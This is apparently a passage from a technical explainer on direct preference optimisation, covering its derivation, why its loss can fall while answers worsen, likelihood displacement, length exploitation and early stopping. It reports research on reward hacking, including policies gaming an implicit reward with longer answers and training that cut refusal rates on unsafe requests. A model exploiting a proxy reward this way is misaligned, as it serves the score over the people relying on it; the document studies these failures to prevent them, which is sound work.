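# Regularisation against reward hacking in direct preference optimisation: learning rate, beta, KL terms, SFT anchoring and model merging

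## How preference pairs train a model without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked one answer as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using an ordinary loss function and a fixed dataset. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers still use DPO, and Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with it, alone or mixed with another loss. Lambert considers it a way to get a solid model,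 but not the best one.

A known weakness of the method is that its loss can keep falling while the model's answers get worse. The usual remedies are forms of regularisation, which limits how far training can change a model to fit its data. Understanding what each remedy does requires knowing the loss and how it is derived.

### From imitation to comparison

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns every possible answer y a probability π(y|x). This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers work with the logarithm of this product because multiplying several hundred numbers below one gives a tiny result. They call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

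Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to maximise the log-probability of those answers. The model learns to imitate good answers, but the dataset has no examples of answers to avoid. Good answers are also laborious to write, and people can often judge which of two finished answers is better with much less effort. Preference training therefore uses pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written answers and a label for the one a person preferred. A strong language model now often supplies the label instead.

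Turning comparisons into a training signal takes some assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. An answer whose reward is one point higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher wins 88%. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any of the predictions, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

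Under this assumption, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. If annotators pick A over C only 80% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three rates, even though the annotators rank the answers consistently. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger model cannot remove this kind of error, because it comes from giving each answer a single score. Cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are the extreme case.

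### Two directions of KL divergence

RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption and then searches for a policy whose answers it scores highly. The reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it has seen, so the search needs a leash. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model, as a reference model π₀, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. (Where no suitable SFT model existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers.)

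The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples drawn from P. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q can change its value. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), averages over the policy's answers, while forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over answers from the reference model.

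Take a prompt with just three possible answers and compare two policies with the reference model:

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that drops B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Policy that favours C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The policy that drops B has a fairly low reverse KL, because B rarely appears among its samples. Its forward KL is large, because nearly half of the reference model's samples are B. For the policy that favours C, reverse KL is the larger of the two, because half of its answers are ones the reference model almost never gives. RLHF uses reverse KL, so it mainly penalises answers that the reference model is unlikely to produce. SFT uses forward KL, since Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that maximising the likelihood of a dataset's answers is the same as minimising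 a forward KL with the dataset in place of the reference model.

Reverse and forward KL also differ in the samples they need, as *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains. Estimating reverse KL requires fresh answers sampled from the policy as it changes, whereas forward KL needs only samples from the fixed reference model.

### The derivation

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises, for each prompt,

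E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E is the average over answers sampled from the policy and β (beta) sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The KL term is an average over the same answers, so both terms fit under one E. Dividing by −β then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β] = E[log(π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all answers. It does not, so divide it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). This leaves over a term, −log Z(x), that does not depend on the policy and so cannot affect which policy is best. The rest is a true KL divergence, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals the normalised denominator:

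π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy thus multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. At β = 0.1, it makes the answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others.

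Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are some 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable sum Z(x) remains, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. The resulting formula for human preferences contains the policy π⋆ and a reference model, but no separate reward. The last step is to replace π⋆ with the trainable policy π and maximise the probability of the labels in the dataset.

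Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution lets a policy represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. DPO also needs fewer models in memory. Lambert counts four for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and because the reference model is frozen, developers can compute its log-probabilities beforehand. In the original experiments on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the DPO model's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

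### The margin, the loss and the gradient

The loss is easiest to handle in the notation of Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Define the margin Δ as the chosen answer's log ratio to the reference model minus the rejected answer's:

Δ = log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

The DPO loss for one pair is then −log σ(βΔ). Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so Δ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, a margin Δ of 10 lowers the loss to 0.31 and a margin of 50 lowers it to 0.007. A larger margin always lowers the loss further, but never to zero.

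A positive margin means that the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability, relative to the rejected one, than the reference model did. The rejected answer can still be the more likely of the two. For example, if the reference model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, a policy that gives them 0.02 and 0.08 has a positive margin but still produces the rejected answer four times as often.

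The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

−βσ(−βΔ)

Because of the minus sign, gradient descent always pushes the margin up. β scales this push, so it affects the size of each training step as well as the shape of the loss. The factor σ(−βΔ) lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability, under the policy's current scoring, that the rejected answer is preferred. It equals one half at the start, where the derivative is −β/2. It rises towards one on pairs that the policy orders badly wrong and falls towards zero on pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate without this weighting, and one of their sample summaries of a forum post, generated by a model trained without it, consists almost entirely of the word "when".

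To get from the margin to the model's weights θ, multiply by the gradient of Δ. The reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish:

gradient of the loss = −βσ(−βΔ) × (∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The bracket raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The reference model survives only inside the weight σ(−βΔ), where it helps determine how quickly the push on a pair dies away. It never reverses the push, as a penalty on distance would do once the policy had gone too far.

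### What the loss leaves out

The derivation starts with a KL penalty, which is an average over every answer the policy might generate, but the final loss contains only the probabilities of answers in the dataset. For each pair, it uses four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Training never samples answers from the policy, so it doesn't measure how its other answers have changed.

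Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected answer 0.4, and a third answer, which appears in no comparison, 0.2. One policy changes these probabilities to 0.72, 0.08 and 0.20, and another changes them to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. Both make the chosen answer nine times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin is log 9, about 2.2, and the DPO loss is identical at every value of β. The reverse KL, however, is 0.29 for the first policy and 1.18 for the second. The RLHF objective would therefore give the second policy a KL penalty four times as large, and it would also include the third answer's reward. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) note in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that the DPO objective leaves open how the policy redistributes probability to achieve its margin.

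Accounts of DPO differ on how much of the KL penalty it keeps. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrict the policy during training. The second description is more accurate, but the constraint holds at the optimum only if the comparisons cover every answer the model could give. A real dataset covers a minuscule share of those answers, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest.

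Researchers speak of reward hacking in DPO, even though it trains no separate reward model, because it fits an implicit reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, this reward is β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and DPO fits it to the preference data just as RLHF fits a reward model. In RLHF, reward hacking, like its near-synonym over-optimisation, describes a policy whose score under the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, concede that the notion is not well defined for DPO, but they report much the same pattern of decline. In RLHF, an overrated answer does harm only once the policy finds it by sampling. In DPO, the error affects the policy immediately, because an answer whose implicit reward is too high is by definition one whose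 probability has risen too much.

Practitioners have five standard remedies. The first is to lower the learning rate or train for less time. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO caught on only after people discovered the "surprisingly low learning rates" it needs. The second is to raise β. The third is to add an explicit KL penalty, or a stronger penalty of the same kind, to the loss. The fourth is SFT anchoring, which adds a supervised loss on the chosen answers. The fifth is model merging, which in its simplest form means averaging the tuned weights with those of the SFT model after DPO.

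## How the DPO loss can be satisfied by worse answers

All five remedies restrict how a policy may lower its loss, so it helps to have a small case in which a policy lowers it badly. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, use a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The dataset holds one comparison for this prompt, in which an annotator preferred B to A. Nobody compared C with anything. Consider two policies that could come out of training:

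| | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (never compared) | Margin | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| P2 | 0.082 | 0.618 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.32 |

Both policies raise the ratio of B's probability to A's tenfold, so their DPO losses are equal at every β (0.58 at β = 0.1). P2 moves probability from A to B. P1 halves the probability of B, the answer the annotator preferred, and produces C 83% of the time.

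Whether P1 is a bad policy depends on what C is. If C is a paraphrase of B, then 98% of P1's answers are good, compared with 92% of P2's. If C is gibberish or dangerous advice, P1 is a very bad policy. Nothing in the dataset shows which kind of answer C is, but each policy's implicit reward still gives it a score. At β = 1, P1's implicit reward predicts that C would beat B in 85% of comparisons, while P2's predicts 33%.

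A worse policy can have a lower loss. Suppose P3 gives A a probability of one in a million, B 0.01 and C nearly all the rest. P3 produces B, the chosen answer, only 1% of the time, but its margin is 9.5 and its loss at β = 0.1 is 0.33, well below P2's.

### Why so many policies share one loss

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues show that the example is typical. Write a policy as a long list of log ratios to the reference model, with one entry for every possible answer. Each comparison then corresponds to a vector q that has 1 in the chosen answer's place, −1 in the rejected answer's place and 0 everywhere else, and the margin is the dot product

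Δ = q · (log π − log π₀)

The q vectors of the whole dataset form the rows of a matrix Q. Any change u to the log-probabilities for which Qu = 0 leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes form the null space of Q. Q has one row per comparison and one column per possible answer, and there are far more possible answers than comparisons, so the null space is enormous.

In the example, Q has the single row (−1, 1, 0). Its null space contains every change that shifts the log-probabilities of A and B equally, whatever the change to C. Going from P2 to P1 lowers the log-probabilities of A and B by about 1.41 each and raises that of C by 1.02. The only other condition is that the probabilities sum to one, so C gains whatever probability A and B lose.

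Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the loss, you can multiply the probabilities of all the compared answers to a prompt by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over the other answers in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss.

When only one label compares two answers, the DPO loss has no minimum, because a larger margin between them always lowers it. Conflicting labels produce a minimum that a policy can reach, and Rafailov and colleagues give the simplest case. One label ranks y₁ above y₂, another ranks y₂ above y₁, and neither includes a third answer, y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can therefore reach the minimum by splitting its answers evenly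 between y₁ and y₂, or by producing y₃ almost every time and giving y₁ and y₂ equal shares of the remaining probability.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the RLHF objective and an altered version, whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, lead to exactly the same DPO loss. If t is the ratio π/π₀ for an answer, reverse KL is the sum of π₀ × t log t over all answers, which is never negative. The sum over just two or three answers can be negative, however, because t log t is negative when t is between 0 and 1, with its lowest value at t = 1/e, about 0.37. A penalty confined to the dataset is therefore lowest when the policy cuts each compared answer to about 37% of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as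 those inside it, every optimal policy for the altered objective cuts all the compared answers, including the chosen ones, to 37% or less of their reference probability. The proof applies to optimal policies and doesn't cover how gradient descent moves towards them.

Gradient descent does not necessarily lead to P1. If a model stored a separate, adjustable score for each of A, B and C and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the DPO gradient would raise B's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. When the margin reached 2.3, the probabilities would be 0.09 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.22 for C, which is a better result than P2.

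Language models have no such separate scores. The same weights produce every answer, so a step that changes the probabilities of A and B also changes that of C. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a dataset with a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and unrelated answers barely changed, but an answer close in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on many pairs together, many of the chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to updates on one answer also changing the probabilities of answers with related meanings.

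Rafailov and colleagues observed the same effect in a toy task small enough to track every possible sequence. A small recurrent network picked one of three actions at each step. They trained it on three demonstrations and then on a single preference, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. With z = βΔ, IPO minimises (z − 1)² and SLiC minimises max(0, 1 − z), so neither loss decreases as z rises beyond 1. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. When the researchers repeated the DPO run with the same settings, the probability ended up on different sequences, as one would expect of a loss with many solutions.

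### When chosen answers become less likely

P1 is an example of likelihood displacement, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines as training that lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The paper calls it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

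Earlier researchers had blamed the phenomenon on limited model capacity, on interference between many training examples or on the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They took statements from a dataset called Persona, to which a model replies with a single token that expresses agreement or disagreement, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The chosen token lost probability in every run. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

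| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

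The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The harmful cases came from pairs with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

Training a model to favour "No" over "Never" can teach it to say "Yes". The model turns the text so far into a vector h, then scores each token by the dot product of h with that token's own vector. For one-token answers, the DPO gradient moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for illustration, that these vectors have two coordinates, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how mild it is. Let "Yes" be (2, 1), "No" (−2, 1) and "Never" (−3, 0). "No" minus "Never" is then (1, 1), and adding this to h changes the score of "Never" by −3,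 of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but only the score of "Yes" rises. This happens because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). For each answer, the model's hidden vectors are summed over all token positions. The score is the dot product of the chosen and rejected answers' sums, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable, which they are not in a real network, so the researchers tested the score on real data. They drew groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained on each group separately.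 The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drops in probability.

Similar pairs are easy to find in the datasets that developers use. The answers in UltraFeedback come from several language models responding to the same prompt, and GPT-4 picks the winner. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one pair in which both answers read "Female." and another in which the chosen answer differs from the rejected one by little more than calling Dan "the protagonist". Identical answers do no harm because their margin stays at zero and produces no gradient, but near-copies do produce one. Yang and colleagues computed gradients for a Llama 3-8B model after SFT, and in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs the gradients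 of the two log-probabilities had a positive dot product. In such a pair, a small step that lowers the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen answer. After DPO, the average log-probability of chosen answers had fallen on the test set too, so the effect is not confined to the training examples.

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a realistic setting by training two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two answers per prompt from the model they were about to train. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were the same type, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused most requests before training, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

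The only aim of the training was to make the models refuse, but DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers. When they kept just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rates rose. This is strong evidence that near-ties caused the damage. Because this dataset consisted mostly of near-ties, the results don't show that DPO usually makes models less safe, and Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

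Harm is also likely in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to worsen mathematical and other reasoning. A question about what to cook for dinner has many good answers, but a sum has only one, so when a correct solution loses probability, there are few other good responses to gain it.

### Which tokens carry the fall, and when it is harmless

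DPO often improves a model even as its chosen answers lose probability. Im and colleagues offer an explanation based on individual tokens. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured how much the log-probability of each answer token changed. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the most negative change in each answer was typically around −10. One such token divides the probability of the whole answer by about 22,000, even if every other token is as likely as before.

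These outliers probably come from tokens to which the model already assigned low probability. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so such tokens can dominate an update. Im and colleagues conclude that displacement mostly affects a limited number of tokens and leaves the model's other predictions largely intact. The distributions fit this conclusion. The group also designed a penalty to hold the pair's combined probability steady, and it mainly shrank the outliers while the overall spread of token changes stayed much the same.

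In the three-answer example, A, B and C are best read as kinds of answer rather than single texts. A single answer of several hundred tokens might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and if training divides this by 22,000, the probability freed is far too small to affect what the model writes. A fall in the probability of one text matters to the extent that the model also becomes less likely to write similar texts.

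Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall in the likelihood of chosen answers is unavoidable. Developers have usually fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. The average log ratio on chosen answers is then approximately −KL(π₀‖π), the negative forward KL. It starts at zero and can only become negative, so any real change to the model lowers their average log-likelihood. As this fall grew in the researchers' plots, quality first improved and then declined. They infer that a moderate fall is necessary for improvement under the standard recipe. The argument is weaker when other models wrote the chosen answers, because the average log ratio then no longer approximates the negative forward KL.

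A high margin also doesn't show what happened to the chosen answers. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, tracked the implicit rewards during DPO. The chosen answers' reward rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. The margin of 27 came almost entirely from making the rejected answers less likely. The chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model, so this isn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. Two modified versions of DPO, one of them DPO-Shift, reached almost the same final margin with higher rewards for the chosen answers. They differed from plain DPO much as P2 differs from P1.

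### Quality against distance from the reference model

The first systematic evidence on how these failures affect quality also comes from Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. For each size they tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β, and saved four intermediate checkpoints and the final model. They measured each model's win rate by having GPT-4 compare its summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. With so few posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is more informative than any one run.

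As the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. Runs with a low β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, mostly peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. DPO can therefore over-optimise without training on the same examples repeatedly.

With the same settings, the 1B model drifted much further from its reference than the larger models did and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model over-optimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. A supplementary experiment with Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data produced similar trends for DPO and SLiC.

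The hump roughly follows a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants,

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

This function rises from zero, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. It predicted win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d was about as accurate as this function. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but not this particular formula.

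Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, propose a reason why training helps at first and hurts later. For small margins the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8

The term −βΔ/2 pushes the margin up and the squared term holds it back. If the pairs were fresh samples from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would on average be proportional to the gradient of reverse KL, so the term would act like the KL penalty in RLHF. But DPO's pairs are fixed, so the match gets worse as the policy moves away from the model that generated them. In a toy problem with four answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was high. Their agreement fell quickly as β decreased and could turn negative at very low β, in which case the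 squared term pushes the policy away from the reference model.

The usual training statistics don't reveal the decline. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the loss and with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no relationship between accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive one, but only because larger models both rank pairs more accurately and write better summaries, and it vanished among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did. In pretraining and SFT, a lower loss generally means a better model, so a developer who also selects DPO checkpoints by loss can easily pick the wrong one.

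### Longer answers

Longer answers are one visible symptom of over-optimisation. Annotators tend to favour them, and a policy can exploit this by writing more without writing better. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was the first study of this effect in DPO. On two datasets of human feedback, DPO models exploited length across a range of settings, and their answers kept getting longer during training after quality had stopped improving. Adding a length correction to the loss kept GPT-4's ratings about as high with shorter answers and raised length-adjusted win rates by up to 15–20%.

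Part of the problem is the loss itself, which uses an answer's log-probability summed over its tokens, so a long answer contributes more terms to the gradient than a short one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO is sensitive to length in this way. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10–40% and improved performance, especially in reasoning.

Length correction did not prevent over-optimisation, however. When Rafailov and colleagues applied it to the 2.8B Pythia model, quality still rose and then fell as KL increased. The correction may even have made the decline worse, and at low KL the corrected model was weaker than the ordinary one. They also found that the length of an answer predicted its implicit reward best in the 1B model and, at every size, in models that had stayed close to the reference. They hypothesise that a policy with little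 capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. Length is one such feature, but others remain after the correction.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested length-corrected DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. The model still over-optimised on the summarisation task when β was 0.01. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected model's answers beat the dataset's chosen ones 58% of the time, compared with 71% for plain DPO. With a trained reward model as the judge, the corrected model won 84% of the time and plain DPO 82%. GPT-4 tends to favour verbose answers as a judge, so its results may understate the value of the correction.

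### Evidence from newer models

The Pythia models date from 2023 and are weak by later standards, but better models still show the hump in Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation experiments. These experiments used one reward model as the ground truth, both to label all the preference pairs and to score the results, which removes any mismatch between annotators and judge. At β = 0.01, DPO on Llama-3.2-3B reached its best win rate after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as the KL grew.

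Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, also with β = 0.01, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and only 34.7% after four, by which point it was clearly worse than with no preference training at all. Meanwhile, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three. The main experiment covers one model and one dataset, at a very low β, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

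Over-optimisation may also affect how confident models are in false statements. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models from the Mistral, Qwen3 and LLaMA-3.1 families and their relatives. They counted wrong answers to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied these confident errors by 10 to 35, with Qwen3-8B's count rising from 50 to 1,768. Some of the increase came from the chat format, but in three model families the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when both received the same plain prompts.

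Post-training includes SFT and sometimes reinforcement learning, so this comparison does not isolate DPO's contribution to the increase. Huang and colleagues tested DPO more directly on Mistral-7B. They capped the margin, so that the loss stopped rewarding further growth, and trained for several epochs. The capped version made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO and did as well on general reasoning tests.

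## Lowering the learning rate and stopping early

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, η, before subtracting it from the weights. DPO needs much lower rates than SFT. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and tested rates from 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. Lowering the rate or ending the run sooner limits how far training moves the policy but doesn't change the loss function, so P1 still has the same loss as P2.

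### Why a lower rate resembles a shorter run

Consider gradient descent on a single pair. One step changes the weights by ηβσ(−βΔ)∇Δ. If the step is small, the margin changes by the dot product of this with ∇Δ, which is ηβσ(−βΔ)G, where G is the squared length of ∇Δ. Assume that G stays constant, as it does when the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the weights) is fixed. Writing u for βΔ and treating the number of steps t as continuous gives

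du/dt = ηβ²Gσ(−u) = ηβ²G/(1 + eᵘ)

Multiply both sides by 1 + eᵘ and integrate from u = 0, where training starts:

u + eᵘ − 1 = ηβ²Gt

The learning rate η and the number of steps t appear only as the product ηt. A run with half the learning rate and the same number of steps therefore ends where the original run was at its halfway point.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a run reaches a margin of 30. Then u = 3 and the left-hand side is 22.1. With the same number of steps at half the learning rate, the left-hand side is 11.0 and the margin is about 23. At a tenth of the rate, they are 2.2 and about 8.6. Early in training the margin is proportional to the rate, but once u is large, halving the rate lowers the margin by only about (log 2)/β, or 7 in this example. Small adjustments to the rate therefore make little difference late in a run.

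A lower learning rate is equivalent to a shorter run even when G isn't constant. With very small steps, the weights follow dθ/dt = −η∇L, where L is the loss, and measuring progress by ηt instead of t removes η from the equation. For any network and dataset, the learning rate then changes only how fast the weights move along their path.

If that path leads to P1, lowering the rate cannot produce P2. Suppose the log-probabilities of A, B and C move in a straight line from the reference model to P1, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. Stopping at half of P1's margin gives A a probability of 0.11, B 0.26 and C 0.62. This policy is closer to the reference model than P1 is, but the chosen answer is still less likely than it was under the reference model, and the answer that nobody compared is twice as likely.

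With many pairs, a model tends to learn patterns common to many of them before those found in only a few, so stopping early favours the common patterns. This helps if the common patterns reflect real quality and the rarer ones are mostly labelling errors. But a preference for longer answers is also a common pattern, and Rafailov and colleagues found that length predicted the implicit reward best in models that had stayed close to the reference.

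### Where the equivalence breaks down

Real training departs from this model in several ways. In a single pass over the dataset, stopping halfway leaves half the pairs unused, while halving the learning rate still uses them all. Each step also uses a random batch of pairs, which adds noise to the weights. For a given ηt, the variance of this noise is roughly proportional to η, so many small steps add less noise than a few large ones.

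Large steps can overshoot, but they also have a regularising effect. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that gradient descent with finite steps behaves approximately as if the loss included a small penalty on the squared length of the gradient, with a weight proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate weakens this penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that such a penalty steers a policy towards regions where its reward model is more accurate. An explicit version of the penalty outperformed a KL penalty in their experiments. Those experiments used reinforcement learning and did not compare learning rates, so they don't show whether a very low rate removes any useful protection in DPO.

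Most developers use the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. In plain gradient descent, margins grow more and more slowly as σ(−βΔ) falls. Adam partly cancels this slowdown because the running average shrinks along with the gradients. Margins can therefore grow faster than the formula predicts, which makes stopping in time more important.

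The learning rate usually changes during a run, so the sum of the rates over all steps replaces ηt. Mahadik and colleagues raised the rate over the first tenth of each run and then lowered it linearly to zero. With this schedule, the sum reaches 46% of its final value by 30% of the steps. A checkpoint saved then also differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run, because the shorter run's rate would already have fallen to zero.

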